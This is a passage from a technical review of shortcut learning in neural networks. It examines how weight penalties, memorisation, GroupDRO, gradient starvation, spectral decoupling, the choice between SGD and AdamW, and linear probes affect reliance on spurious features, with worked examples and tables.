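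The mistake is in the last step of the proof. L2 shrinks the weights along the *eigenvectors* of the inputs' covariance matrix, which are the uncorrelated directions in which the inputs vary. Hong and colleagues treat this as if it shrank the coefficient of each input. In the example, one eigenvector is (0.42, 0.91), along which core and shortcut rise together. The other is (0.91, −0.42), along which they differ. The unpenalised weights are (1, 0), which can be written as

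$$(1,\,0) = 0.42\,(0.42,\,0.91) + 0.91\,(0.91,\,-0.42)$$

Without a penalty, the two shortcut parts cancel. A penalty of 0.1 multiplies the first part by 0.98, because the inputs vary a lot in that direction, and the second by 0.61, because they vary little in the other. The parts no longer cancel, which leaves a positive shortcut weight. The weight vector as a whole still gets shorter, consistent with the proof, even though its shortcut entry grows.

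The same effect appears in Hong and colleagues' appendix. They varied the correlation between the shortcut and an unknown concept in training, then measured the squared error on a test set where the shortcut was random.

| Correlation in training | No penalty | L1 | L2 | EYE | Causal effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.04 | 0.76 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.20 | 0.00 |
| 0.15 | 0.55 | 0.00 | 0.60 | 1.57 | 0.00 |
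| 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.00 | 1.32 | 4.30 | 0.00 |
| 0.41 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 1.48 | 5.89 | 0.00 |

All these models fit the training data almost perfectly, so their test error comes almost entirely from the weight on the shortcut. At a correlation of 0.33, L2 quadrupled the error, which implies that it roughly doubled the shortcut's coefficient. L2 worked very well when the correlation was near zero, where the shortcut mostly duplicated a known concept. The model could get the same information from the known concepts, which carry no penalty.

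A second proposition gives conditions under which each penalty removes the shortcut completely. It covers one known concept C and one unknown concept U, with true coefficients β_c and β_u, and a shortcut S that is an exact mixture, δ_c C + δ_u U. The penalty here applies to all three coefficients. The model can put a weight t on the shortcut, subtract δ_c t and δ_u t from the other two weights, and leave every training prediction unchanged. L2 picks the t with the smallest sum of squares:

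$$t = \frac{\beta_c\delta_c + \beta_u\delta_u}{1 + \delta_c^2 + \delta_u^2}$$

This is zero only if β_c δ_c + β_u δ_u is zero. For independent concepts of equal variance, plain L2 therefore removes the shortcut completely only if the shortcut is uncorrelated with the label.

For L1, the condition is that δ_c + δ_u is at most 1. Standardising the inputs to unit variance doesn't guarantee this, although Hong and colleagues say it does. For independent concepts, standardising makes the *squares* of δ_c and δ_u add up to 1. If the values are 0.6 and 0.8, for example, δ_c + δ_u is 1.4, and L1 moves weight onto the shortcut.

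The causal effect penalty succeeds in the table because it was much heavier on the shortcut than on anything else. In the synthetic experiments, Hong and colleagues set its strengths by hand, using their knowledge of which input was the shortcut. The results show that a penalty targeted at the shortcut can work, but anyone who knows which input to target could simply delete it.

### Core features suppressed along with shortcuts

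Hong and colleagues' main experiments follow the same pattern. They built a synthetic label from two known and two unknown concepts and added one of three shortcuts. When the shortcut was a mixture of known concepts, every penalty reduced reliance on it. When it depended on the unknown concepts, or was a noisy copy of the label, only the causal effect penalty did. L1 gave all the weight to a shortcut that summarised both unknown concepts, because using one coefficient incurs a smaller penalty than using two. L2 divided the weight between the shortcut and the concepts. In a small neural network, the penalties failed even when the shortcut was a mixture of known concepts.

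They then tested the penalties on three real datasets. On Coloured MNIST, with the colours reversed in the test set, raising the penalty from 0.001 to 0.1 improved the AUC by nearly 0.9. (Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.) On MultiNLI, penalties above 0.01 reduced the weight on negation but also made predictions worse. The penalties had little success on the third task, predicting how long patients stay in intensive care, where the shortcuts closely tracked the answer in training.

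On the first two datasets, every penalty except the causal effect one pushed the weights of the unknown concepts, which are core features, close to zero along with those of the shortcuts. Results on Coloured MNIST were still good, possibly because the known concepts were enough to predict the label. L1 and L2 didn't penalise those concepts, although EYE pushed their weights close to zero too. The known concepts also came from a network that Hong and colleagues had trained on data with random colours. Under L1 and L2, the model could therefore replace the shortcut with a clean, unpenalised core feature, an option it doesn't have under ordinary weight decay.

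### Memorising the exceptions

Neural networks trained with little or no penalty often rely heavily on shortcuts. Bombari and Mondelli found this in a two-layer network trained on Coloured MNIST and on the boats and trucks. The two-input example understates this risk because its unpenalised model ignores the shortcut.

The difference is that networks can memorise. Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, show that even a linear classifier will memorise. Their data resemble the two-input example, with a core input of size 1 and a shortcut of size 10 that is right 90% of the time, but add 298 noise inputs. They trained on 1,000 examples with cross-entropy and no penalty. The classifier got every training example right, with a loss of about one billionth. On new examples, it was right about 90% of the time when the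 shortcut agreed with the label and about 30% of the time when it didn't.

With cross-entropy and perfectly separable data, long training leads to the classifier with the smallest weights that still gives every example a *margin* (the score in favour of the correct answer) of at least 1. A large shortcut gives most examples that margin with very little weight. Each exception has its own random pattern of noise, so the classifier can raise its margin by adding a weight along that pattern. With d noise inputs, this raises the exception's margin in proportion to d but changes the other examples' margins only in proportion to √d. Puli and colleagues prove that with few enough exceptions, enough noise inputs and a large enough shortcut, this classifier depends more on the shortcut than on the core feature. They report that adding an L2 penalty did not prevent this.

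The effect of memorisation can be calculated exactly for ridge regression. Give each of the n training examples a private input of size e, which is zero for all the others, like a speck of dust on a single photograph. Suppose the core and shortcut inputs leave an error ρ on some example. The private weight removes part of that error at the price of some penalty, and with the best private weight the remaining cost of the example is

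$$\frac{\rho^2}{2n}\cdot\frac{\lambda}{\lambda + e^2/n}$$

Every error on the training data now matters less by the same factor, so the core and shortcut weights are the same as they would be with no private inputs and a penalty of λ + e²/n. The ability to memorise therefore acts like extra regularisation on the shared features. With 1,000 examples and e² = 300, the extra penalty is 0.3. Even when λ is almost zero and the model fits every training example, its output on a new reversed example is −0.01, as in the row for 0.3 in the first table.

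Bombari and Mondelli prove something very similar for *random features* models, which are two-layer networks with a fixed random first layer. When the network is very wide, it makes the same predictions as ridge regression with a penalty of

$$\tilde\lambda = \frac{2d}{n}\cdot\frac{\tilde\mu^2}{\mu_1^2} + \frac{2d}{\mu_1^2\,p}\,\lambda$$

Here 2d is the number of inputs, p is the width, μ₁ measures the linear part of the activation function and μ̃ the nonlinear part. The first term remains when λ is zero, because the nonlinear part acts like an input unique to each example. In the experiments with λ = 0, the tanh activation was equivalent to a penalty of about 0.05, and the network relied on the shortcut. A nearly linear activation was equivalent to a penalty of about 0.005, and the network's reliance on the shortcut was close to zero.

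Networks trained on photographs also show signs of memorising exceptions to the shortcut. In *The Pitfalls of Memorization*, Bayat, Pezeshki and colleagues (2025) estimated how much a network's prediction on each Waterbirds training image depended on having trained on that image. This dependence was higher for birds on the wrong background, which suggests that the network had memorised more of them. For a linear model with a vanishing penalty, they prove that a strong shortcut does no lasting harm if the examples have no individual noise. The model learns the shortcut first, but eventually has to use the core feature to fit the exceptions. With enough individual noise, it memorises the exceptions instead and follows the shortcut on almost every new example.

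They also propose a training method that predicts each image's label with networks that had not trained on that image, then shifts the training scores so that images those networks get wrong count for more. Worst-group accuracy rose from 72.6% to 88.1% on Waterbirds and from 47.2% to 90.5% on CelebA. The method isn't a weight penalty, but its results support the idea that a network stops learning about the core feature from exceptions it has memorised.

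### When a heavy penalty helps

Sagawa and colleagues found in 2019 that the benefit of a penalty heavy enough to prevent memorisation depends on the training objective. They compared ordinary training with GroupDRO, which minimises the loss on the worst-performing group, at standard and strong L2 penalties.

| Dataset and penalty | Worst group in training, ordinary | Worst group in training, GroupDRO | Worst group in test, ordinary | Worst group in test, GroupDRO |
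|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, standard | 100.0% | 100.0% | 60.0% | 76.9% |
| Waterbirds, strong | 35.7% | 97.5% | 21.3% | 84.6% |
| CelebA, standard | 99.9% | 100.0% | 41.1% | 41.1% |
| CelebA, strong | 40.4% | 93.4% | 37.8% | 86.7% |

On its own, the strong penalty caused the large drop on Waterbirds described earlier. The three-point loss on CelebA could be sampling error, since a similar CelebA result in the same paper had a standard deviation of 3.7 points, but there is no sign that the penalty helped. With GroupDRO, the same penalties raised worst-group accuracy by about 8 points on Waterbirds and 46 on CelebA.

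The training columns show why the results differ. At the standard penalty, both methods fit every group almost perfectly, so GroupDRO has no high-loss group to prioritise. At the strong penalty, no network can fit all the training data. Ordinary training fits the smallest group poorly because that group hardly affects the average loss. GroupDRO minimises the worst group's loss, and with memorisation restricted, it can do so only by learning features that work for every group.

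The private inputs reproduce this pattern. Take the same 1,000 examples, 950 of which agree with the shortcut, and compare ordinary training with a version that gives the 950 and the 50 equal total weight. If an example has weight p in the loss, its effective weight for the core and shortcut inputs works out as

$$q = \frac{1}{e^2 + \lambda/p}$$

When λ is close to zero, q is the same for every example, whatever p is. Reweighting then has no effect, because the model fits every example. When λ is large, q is almost proportional to p, and the dataset is effectively close to balanced for the core and shortcut inputs. At λ = 10, the effective correlation between shortcut and label is 0.12 instead of 0.9. The table gives the output on a new reversed example.

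| λ | Ordinary training | Both groups weighted equally |
|---|---|---|
| Close to 0 | −0.01 | −0.01 |
| 1 | −0.29 | +0.04 |
| 10 | −0.16 | +0.05 |

The same penalty makes the ordinarily trained model worse and improves the GroupDRO model. GroupDRO adjusts the weight on each group during training, but Sagawa and colleagues also tested fixed, equal group weights, and they tuned the penalty and the length of training for each method. Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 63.7% for ordinary training, 88.0% for equal weighting and 91.4% for GroupDRO. On CelebA the figures were 47.8%, 83.3% and 88.9%.

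This doesn't hold for every network. On MultiNLI, stronger L2 penalties gave similar or worse results even with GroupDRO, although stopping training early helped. The weight decay sweep in the previous section showed that a strong penalty on BERT also destroys features from pretraining, which may cancel any benefit from less memorisation.

Ordinary training can also benefit from a penalty if it penalises memorisation more than the core feature. If the private weights have their own penalty μ, the effective penalty on the core and shortcut inputs is λ(1 + e²/(nμ)). With e²/n = 0.3 and both λ and μ set to 0.05, the effective penalty is 0.35, and the model gets reversed examples wrong. Raising only μ to 0.5 lowers the effective penalty to 0.08, and the model then gets reversed examples right, with an output of +0.47.

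Plain L2 in a one-layer model can't separate memorised exceptions from stronger signals. In a deeper network it might, because each exception is a weak signal, and weight decay across two layers removes weak signals but only shrinks strong ones. This could explain why Barsbey and colleagues got such large gains from L2 on their planted shortcuts, but nobody has measured memorisation and shortcut reliance together across a range of weight decay strengths.

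A penalty can also help when the shortcut is rare. *Understanding Rare Spurious Correlations in Neural Networks* (2022) identifies two ranges of settings in which L2 makes a linear regression more accurate and less sensitive to the shortcut. A pattern that appears in only a few training examples is more like a memorised detail than like a background that appears in nearly all of them, so we can infer little about Waterbirds from this result.

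### Gradient starvation

A shortcut can also hinder learning of the core feature before the network starts memorising examples. With cross-entropy, an example with margin k contributes to the gradient in proportion to 1/(1 + eᵏ), which is 0.5 at a margin of 0 and 0.007 at a margin of 5. Once the network uses the shortcut to classify most examples confidently, those examples contribute almost nothing to learning the core feature. *Gradient Starvation* (Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues, 2021) defines one feature as *starving* another if making the first stronger lowers the trained network's response to the second.

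"Gradient Starvation: A Learning Proclivity in Neural Networks" proves that learning one feature can hinder learning another. The proof covers a simplified, nearly linear network with two features of unequal strength that overlap slightly across the training examples. The loss includes an L2 penalty on the weights, so such a penalty doesn't rule out starvation. The paper also describes a small network trained on two interlocking crescents of points. When the crescents were moved slightly apart, so that a straight line could just separate them, the network learned only the horizontal position and ignored the curved shape. Weight decay did not change this, and neither did dropout, batch normalisation or longer training.

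The shortcut shouldn't starve the core feature of gradient permanently if the training data has enough exceptions, meaning examples where the shortcut fails. Barsbey and colleagues argue that these exceptions dominate the gradient once the network is confident about everything else, and that they push the network towards the core feature. The core feature stays weak if the exceptions are extremely rare or the network memorises them.

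A recent proof supports the first of these conditions. In *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026) study a two-layer ReLU network. The core feature is whether two inputs differ, and the shortcut is a single input. Every training batch is new, so the network cannot rely on memorisation. The shortcut grows exponentially fast, and the large margins it produces then suppress the core feature. If exceptions are rare enough, accuracy approaches 100% on ordinary examples and 0% on exceptions, even with enough data to learn the core feature if the shortcut were absent. When exceptions make up a fixed share of the data, simulations suggest that the network eventually learns the core feature but also keeps the shortcut.

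### Penalising outputs instead of weights

Pezeshki and colleagues propose a remedy called *spectral decoupling*, which replaces the penalty on the weights with a penalty on the network's outputs. For an example with margin m, the loss becomes

$$\ln(1 + e^{-m}) + \tfrac{\lambda}{2}\,m^2$$

As the margin m grows, the first term always falls but the second rises, so their sum has a minimum at a finite margin. This margin is the same for every example, about 1.63 at λ = 0.1. In the simplified network, the new penalty exactly cancels the interaction through which a strong feature hinders the learning of a weak one.

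In the two-input example, the model must set the shortcut's weight to zero to give every example the same margin, because any other weight would produce a larger margin where the shortcut agrees than where it doesn't. Since the penalty no longer falls on the weights, using a large input no longer incurs a smaller penalty than using a small one. Squared error without a weight penalty has the same effect, which is why the shortcut's weight is zero in the first row of the first table.

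In a harder version of Coloured MNIST, a quarter of the labels are wrong, so colour predicts the training labels better than the digit does. Spectral decoupling raised test accuracy on this version from 23.7% to 68.4%, close to the 73.0% of a network trained on grey images. On CelebA, it raised worst-group accuracy from 40.4% to 83.2% but lowered average accuracy by three points.

Both results depended on favourable tuning. For Coloured MNIST, the researchers tuned every method on the test data, as is usual for that benchmark. For CelebA, they used a variant that has four settings to tune and pulls outputs towards a chosen value instead of zero.

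Spectral decoupling didn't remove the colour signal either. When Pezeshki and colleagues erased the digits and left only the reversed colours, the network scored 9.4%, far below chance and the same as a network trained without spectral decoupling. It had learned both features but was much less confident about colour, so the digit usually outweighed colour when both were present. With so many wrong labels, the digit can't give every example the same margin, so the argument for a shortcut weight of zero no longer applies.

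Puli and colleagues later developed a family of losses on the same principle. The loss on an example falls until its margin reaches a threshold, then rises. They prove that, in a linear setting with fewer input dimensions than training examples, a classifier with equal margins on all training examples uses only the core feature. Most neural networks don't meet that condition and could, in principle, equalise the margins by memorising the examples. In tests on image and language tasks, the new losses still did as well as or better than methods that need more computation because they train a second network to correct the first. When no shortcut labels were available, even for choosing settings, the new losses beat both those methods and ordinary training every time.

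## Why the same shortcut fares differently under SGD and AdamW

In the ridge example, the effect of the penalty depended on the shortcut's total strength. How that strength is divided among the inputs makes no difference under SGD with coupled L2, but it can decide the outcome under AdamW. In Ortega's MNIST experiment, networks trained with AdamW relied on the shortcut much less than those trained with SGD when it occupied four inputs, and much more when it occupied 196.

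### Adam before weight decay

Earlier evidence had favoured Adam. Vasudeva, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *The Rich and the Simple*, trained a two-layer network to tell the digit 0 from 1 and 2, using images with a small corner patch whose colour always matched the class. When they swapped the colours in the test images, the network scored 66.6% after training with SGD and 86.0% with Adam. Ortega repeated the experiment and got 66.2% and 90.2%.

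Vasudeva and colleagues attribute the difference to step sizes. SGD moves each weight in proportion to its gradient, so the dominant feature grows fastest. Adam behaves more like *sign descent*, which moves every weight by the same amount in the direction that lowers the loss, so weaker features grow too. They prove that on artificial data where a bent boundary separates the classes best, gradient descent learns a straight boundary based on one input, while sign descent learns a bent one based on two.

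On the standard benchmarks, Adam clearly outperformed SGD only on text. Worst-group accuracy rose from 72.0% with SGD to 73.4% with Adam on Waterbirds, and from 67.6% to 68.2% on CelebA, both within the variation between runs. On the text datasets, it rose from 54.4% to 67.2% for MultiNLI and from 43.7% to 69.6% for CivilComments. But SGD's average accuracy on CivilComments was also almost 11 points lower, so SGD may simply have trained that network badly.

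Adam's advantage also depends on the data. In *How do simple rotations affect the implicit bias of Adam?*, DePavia, Charisopoulos and Willett (2025) rotated the artificial data by less than six degrees, and Adam then learned a worse straight boundary than gradient descent did. This can happen because Adam sets a separate step size for each weight, so its behaviour depends on which axes describe the data. In *To Use or not to Use Muon*, Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath (2026) gave each MNIST digit its own marker pixel and compared SGD with Muon, a newer optimiser that also learns strong and weak features at similar speeds. When tested on digits without the marker, SGD did better if the marker had been faint in training, and Muon did better if it had been bright.

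These experiments used little or no weight decay, and Vasudeva and colleagues left AdamW to future work.

### A patch and a tint

Ortega's experiment uses two versions of the shortcut. One adds 1.25 to each of four inputs, like a bright corner patch, and the other adds about 0.18 to each of 196 inputs, like a faint tint. These amounts are added for one class and subtracted for the other. The network has 64 hidden units and a second layer with fixed weights.

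Ortega trained it with a range of penalties and compared the methods at a training loss of 0.10, about half what a predictor using only the shortcut would get, so every network must have learned something about the digits. Comparing at equal λ would have been misleading. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found in *Understanding the Generalization of Stochastic Gradient Adam in Learning Neural Networks* that test error rose sharply under Adam with coupled L2 once λ passed 0.05, while AdamW tolerated 0.5.

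| Method | Reversed, 4 inputs | Reversed, 196 inputs | Absent, 4 inputs | Absent, 196 inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SGD with L2 | 46.9% | 46.9% | 98.2% | 98.2% |
| Adam with L2 | 46.4% | 50.6% | 98.1% | 98.1% |
| AdamW | 76.8% | 24.0% | 98.3% | 94.3% |
| SGD confined to a ball | 47.1% | 47.1% | 98.2% | 98.2% |
| SGD confined to a box | 76.4% | 20.8% | 98.0% | 93.6% |

When the shortcut is reversed, AdamW scores 29.9 points higher than SGD with L2 on the patch and 22.9 points lower on the tint. The 95% intervals are about ±4 and ±5 points, respectively.

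Weight decay increased reliance on the shortcut under both optimisers. Under SGD, a stronger L2 penalty pushed accuracy on reversed images well below chance. Without decay, Adam got 96.2% of reversed images right with the patch version of the shortcut and 95.7% with the tint version. With AdamW at λ = 20, accuracy fell to 75.0% with the patch and 31.9% with the tint, so decay increased reliance on the tint much more. The near-equal scores without decay suggest that most of the difference between patch and tint comes from the decay.

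### Why SGD with L2 treats them alike

Suppose we rotate all the inputs and apply the same rotation to the network's starting weights. Every product w · x stays the same, so the outputs and the loss do too. The gradient and the penalty's contribution λw rotate with the weights, so after every step of SGD the weights are a rotated copy of what they would have been. The patch and the tint differ only by such a change of axes (strictly, a reflection), so SGD with L2 must make the same predictions for both. In a numerical check on ten pairs of networks, the two networks in each pair agreed on all 3,920 predictions.

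L2 regularisation acts like a limit on the sum of squared weights, which confines them to a ball. A ball extends equally far in every direction, so rotating the shortcut doesn't change how much weight the network can give it.

### Why AdamW does not

AdamW's decay acts more like a limit on each weight separately. To see why, replace Adam's step with sign descent:

$$w \leftarrow (1-\eta\lambda)\,w - \eta\,\operatorname{sign}(g)$$

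A weight stops moving when the decay and the step cancel. The corresponding condition for SGD with L2 is that the decay cancels the gradient itself:

$$\text{sign descent with decay: } w = -\frac{\operatorname{sign}(g)}{\lambda} \qquad\quad \text{SGD with L2: } w = -\frac{g}{\lambda}$$

Under SGD, an input with a small gradient gets a small weight. Under sign descent, any weight whose gradient keeps the same sign reaches the limit of 1/λ, however small that gradient is. A faint tint produces a small but consistent gradient at each of its inputs, so sign descent gives the tint far more weight than SGD would.

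Xie and Li (2024), in *Implicit Bias of AdamW*, proved a general version for AdamW when every step uses the full dataset. If the weights converge, they converge to a point that meets the standard first-order conditions for minimising the training loss with no weight larger than 1/λ in magnitude. The allowed region is a box, which, unlike a ball, extends further towards its corners than towards its faces.

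The shortcut direction u has k entries of size 1/√k, where k is the number of inputs it occupies. If no weight can exceed B, a hidden unit aligns most strongly with the shortcut when all k weights equal B:

$$\max\; w \cdot u = k \times B \times \frac{1}{\sqrt{k}} = B\sqrt{k}$$

In a box, the cap is 2B for the patch and 14B for the tint, while in a ball of radius R it is R for both. Weight used for the shortcut in a ball also leaves less for the digit. In a box, each weight has its own limit, so aligning with the tint takes nothing away from the digit.

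Ortega tested whether the shape of the limit matters by training networks with plain SGD and no penalty, and moving the weights back inside either a ball or a box after each step. In the bottom two rows of the table, the ball gives almost the same scores as SGD with L2, and the box comes within about three points of AdamW on reversed images. Since only the shape differs between these two rows, a box is enough to produce the reversal.

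Adam with coupled L2 uses Adam's step sizes without confining the weights to the box. If it settles, the gradient and the penalty cancel, as they do for SGD with L2. Its results were close to those of SGD with L2 on both versions, although the uncertainty is too large to rule out a modest difference. Sign descent with decoupled decay showed the reversal. The cause therefore seems to be decoupled decay combined with Adam's steps, since neither produces the large reversal alone.

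The sizes of the weights fit this account. Under SGD with L2, the average alignment between a hidden unit and the shortcut is 0.084 for both the patch and the tint. The results imply that the box caps alignment with the patch at about 0.06, below the L2 level, and the average unit reaches 99% of that cap. The implied cap for the tint is about 0.34, which lets the average alignment rise above the L2 level to 0.148. For shortcuts of intermediate spread, AdamW's advantage became a disadvantage somewhere between 9 and 25 inputs.

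### A linear model with exact answers

Ortega also worked out a linear example. The core feature occupies four inputs, and its strength Z has mean 1 and variance 0.1. The shortcut has strength 1 and agrees with the label 90% of the time. The model's weight is a along the core feature and b along the shortcut. The table lists three solutions with equal training loss, plus the unconstrained solution for comparison.

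| Limit on weights | Inputs the shortcut occupies | a | b | Accuracy, shortcut reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | any number | 0.78 | 0.17 | 99.3% |
| Ball | any number | 0.49 | 0.27 | 91.9% |
| Box | 1 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 94.3% |
| Box | 4 | 0.43 | 0.43 | 50.0% |

In both box solutions every weight is at its limit, so a is B√4 and b is B√k. Their ratio depends only on how many inputs each feature occupies, not on how well it predicts the label. When both features occupy four inputs, a equals b, and the score on a reversed example is a(Z − 1), which has the right sign half the time.

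### Where the box stops describing AdamW

The box only approximates AdamW. With the patch, AdamW's average alignment was 57% of its nominal cap, and none of its shortcut weights were within 10% of 1/λ. Weights can also exceed 1/λ, as at least one did in 111 of the 1,800 AdamW networks trained with decay, by up to 26%.

Xie and Li saw similar departures when they trained a small language model. The model's largest weight settled within the limit under some settings of Adam's running averages, but not under the defaults of 0.9 and 0.999, which Ortega used. For settings like these, Xie and Li's bound is close to 1/λ only if ηλ is much smaller than 0.001. In Ortega's runs with decay, ηλ was between 0.001 and 0.06. Xie and Li also expect noisy gradients to keep weights well short of the limit.

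Training on small batches can make Adam behave less like sign descent. *Implicit Bias of Per-sample Adam on Separable Data* (Baek, Song and Yun, 2025) proved that on some datasets, Adam without weight decay reaches the same classifier as gradient descent if it sees one example at a time. The learning rate matters too. In deep linear networks trained at a constant rate, the solution Adam tends towards depends on the starting weights, according to *Watch Your Step* (Gronich and Vardi, 2026).

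One of Ortega's tests shows a difference between AdamW and SGD that the box can't explain. Randomly rotating all 392 inputs together mixes the digit with the shortcut and spreads both out. After the rotation, the box and the ball performed equally well, but AdamW was still six to eight points ahead of SGD with L2.

### When the reversal fades

The reversal appeared again on three new samples of digits, with smaller and larger learning rates, and with twice as much training. It depended more on the shortcut's strength. Halving the strength increased AdamW's disadvantage on the tint to about 45 points, and doubling it removed the disadvantage. AdamW kept its advantage on the patch in both cases.

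When the shortcut was right 90% of the time instead of 95%, AdamW's advantage on the patch fell to 2 points and its disadvantage on the tint fell to 9. At 80%, both gaps nearly vanished. This is partly because a network can't reach a loss of 0.10 by relying on such an unreliable shortcut. Ortega therefore also compared the methods at half the loss of a shortcut-only predictor, as in the main experiment. AdamW's disadvantage on the tint was then about 36 points at both 90% and 80%, but its advantage on the patch returned only at 90%, to 12 points.

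These results come from one small task in which the shortcut has its own inputs. In a photograph, the background and the object share pixels, so the results can't show which optimiser would do better on Waterbirds.

### What changes inside the network

Networks trained with AdamW do poorly with the tint even though they still encode the digit. Ortega fitted linear probes to the hidden activations, using images without the shortcut, and the probes identified the digit with 97.0% to 98.8% accuracy for every training method. Ortega concludes that the tint mostly changes how the readout weighs the features, and much less what the features contain.

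This supports the readout view's claim that the core feature survives, but not its claim about where the change happens. The second layer was fixed in these networks, so training could only change the first. Training changed how strongly the hidden units responded to the shortcut relative to the digit, and the fixed readout added up those responses. The gaps were similar when Ortega also trained the second layer.

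Further probes gave mixed results on how much of the difference a new readout could repair. Ortega fitted six versions, with different penalties and scalings, and tested them on images with the shortcut reversed. With the patch, AdamW's features beat those from SGD with L2 by 24 to 31 points in every version. With the tint, the sign of the gap depended on the probe, and some intervals extended more than 20 points either side. These probes are also a weaker test than last-layer retraining on balanced data. They were fitted on images without the shortcut, so nothing in the fitting discouraged them from using hidden units that respond to it.

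The patch is more concentrated than the tint in the input, but not necessarily in the representation. Each version of the shortcut varies along a single input direction u, so a hidden unit with weights w receives one number from it, w · u. Ortega did not count the directions that either version occupies in the representation or probe for the shortcut itself, so the experiment neither supports nor contradicts the view that weight decay concentrates a shortcut there.

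In a deep network, the number of pixels a shortcut covers may not predict how AdamW treats it. The box applies to the weights of every layer, and each later layer takes the previous layer's activations as its inputs. A patch that covers four pixels could change hundreds of those activations, so to the later layer it would be more like a tint, with its signal spread across many inputs.

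## Is the shortcut still in the representation, and in how many directions?

To find out whether weight decay removes a shortcut or concentrates it, researchers have to look for the shortcut inside the network and count the directions it uses. A patch that alters hundreds of activations may still use only one direction, if those activations always change together. A probe can reliably detect a shortcut if it has the right controls. Counting directions is harder, because the most obvious method gives the same count for every network.

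### What to compare a probe with

A linear probe for the background in Waterbirds predicts water or land from the frozen representation. If both backgrounds are equally common, guessing gives 50% accuracy, but this is rarely the most useful comparison.

A probe on an untrained network can do far better than guessing, because random layers scramble their input without erasing it. In *What shapes feature representations?*, Hermann and Lampinen (2020) used images of objects with seven possible shapes, textures and colours, so guessing would be right 14.3% of the time. In an AlexNet (an early image classifier) with random weights, a linear probe on the last convolutional layer identified the colour perfectly. For images of large letters made up of small copies of another letter, a probe on the same untrained layer identified either letter more than 60% of the time, compared with 4.3% for guessing.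 In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) found that a probe on the last hidden layer of an untrained network could read one of its 32 binary inputs with at least 98% accuracy.

A probe may detect a shortcut 98% of the time after training even if training did nothing to make it detectable, so it helps to run the same probe on the raw pixels and on the network before training (or before fine-tuning, if it was pretrained). A linear probe can read a coloured border directly from the pixels, so finding the border in a representation shows only that the network has preserved it. Telling a lake from a forest is harder for a linear probe on pixels, so if the probe does much better on the representation, the network has made the distinction easier to detect.

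Hermann and Lampinen compared trained networks with an untrained one. Training made the feature that a network had to name easier to decode and the other features harder, although probes still decoded those more often than chance. In one experiment, which resembles a core feature with a shortcut, the network had to name one feature, such as shape, while another, such as colour, matched it between 10% and 90% of the time. The matching feature usually stayed about as easy to decode as in the untrained network or became harder to decode. The strength of the match made little difference until it reached 90%, when the feature became slightly easier to decode.

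In Hermann and Lampinen's image experiments, when two features both predicted the label perfectly, the networks favoured one of them. For example, colour remained almost perfectly decodable from AlexNet, but shape became harder to decode than before training. This fits the finding that last-layer retraining can fail when the shortcut is always right. All these experiments used a light weight decay of 0.0001, so training can suppress a feature even without a heavy penalty. A study of heavy weight decay therefore needs a lightly regularised network for comparison.

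A high probe score doesn't show that the network uses the feature either. In another experiment, Hermann and Lampinen gave a small network an easy feature, which a linear classifier could read from the input, and a hard one, which required a nonlinear calculation. The network relied on the easy feature even when it agreed with the label 80% of the time and the hard one agreed 90% of the time. Probes found the easy feature fairly accurately even when it was unrelated to the label, but found the hard feature reliably only when the network was using it. Shortcuts are usually easy features, so finding a shortcut in the representation is probably weaker evidence that the network uses it than finding a core feature would be.

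### Probes that read the bird instead

On ordinary Waterbirds images, a background probe can also succeed by using features of the bird. *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (Kumar, Tan and Sharma, 2022) proves that the probe will often use them even when the background features alone would give 100% accuracy.

The reason is the same preference for large margins that led Puli and colleagues' classifier to rely on a shortcut. The margin is the distance from the decision boundary to the nearest example. Suppose the background feature is +2 or −2 on most images but only +1 or −1 on a few where the background is hard to see. The bird feature is always +1 or −1, and it agrees with the background on all the hard images but not on some of the easy ones. A probe that uses only the background has a margin of 1. If the bird gets half as much weight as the background,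 the margin rises to 1.34, because the hard images move further from the boundary and the only images that move closer are easy ones that started at a distance of 2.

This is a serious problem for methods that delete whatever a probe finds. Kumar and colleagues trained text classifiers that didn't use the shortcut, then repeatedly fitted a probe for the shortcut and deleted its direction from the representation. A good removal method would have left the classifiers' accuracy unchanged. On MultiNLI, where the shortcut was negation, accuracy fell to chance unless negation and the label were completely uncorrelated in the probe's data. That fall could be mistaken for evidence that the classifiers relied on negation.

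Stopping the deletions early didn't solve the problem. Kumar and colleagues used a synthetic task in which the label was whether a sentence contained a number word and the shortcut was the sentence's length, with an 80% match between the two. By the time accuracy began to drop, changing the length shifted the predicted probability by about 25 percentage points. The deletions had mixed the two features, so a classifier that had ignored length now depended on it.

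The solution is to fit and test the probe on data where the label doesn't help predict the spurious feature. Izmailov and colleagues did this by balancing the groups, and Kumar and colleagues did it for their clean probes by using only examples with the same label. Among waterbirds alone, for instance, the type of bird doesn't help predict the background.

Doctors often treat a collapsed lung by inserting a chest tube, so a network meant to detect collapsed lungs may detect tubes instead. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li et al., 2026) studies 19,237 chest X-rays, of which 1,423 show a tube. All but 170 of those also show a collapsed lung. The paper probes the representations of RAD-DINO, a network pretrained on chest X-rays, and detects tubes with an AUC of 0.934. Predicting tubes from the diagnosis alone gives 0.886, so most of that score could have come from signs of the collapsed lung.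 When only X-rays with the same diagnosis are compared, the AUC is 0.870. The tube is therefore clearly in the representation, although the 0.934 was not good evidence of it.

Probing within a class leaves few examples of the rare combinations, so the probe needs regularisation, as a retrained readout does. The amount of regularisation can affect which direction the probe finds. *Pretty Linear Liars* (2026) compares probes with and without a ridge penalty and reports that unpenalised probes tend to find directions that predict a feature well but that the network doesn't use. One plausible cause is that an unpenalised probe can put large weights on directions in which the representation hardly varies. The ridge directions were close to those found by a method that searches for directions by intervening on the network. The paper recommends choosing the probe's penalty by how well interventions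 along its direction work, not by its accuracy.

### When a linear probe finds nothing

A linear probe can also fail to find a shortcut that is still present. *LEACE* (2023) proves exactly when this kind of probe must fail. No linear classifier can beat a constant guess if the average representation is the same for every value of the feature, and if the averages differ, some linear classifier can. (Here "beat" means having a lower loss, for losses such as cross-entropy.)

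The paper also gives the smallest change to a representation that makes the averages equal. First, it rescales the representation so that it varies equally in all directions. Next, it deletes the direction in which the averages differ, and then it undoes the rescaling:

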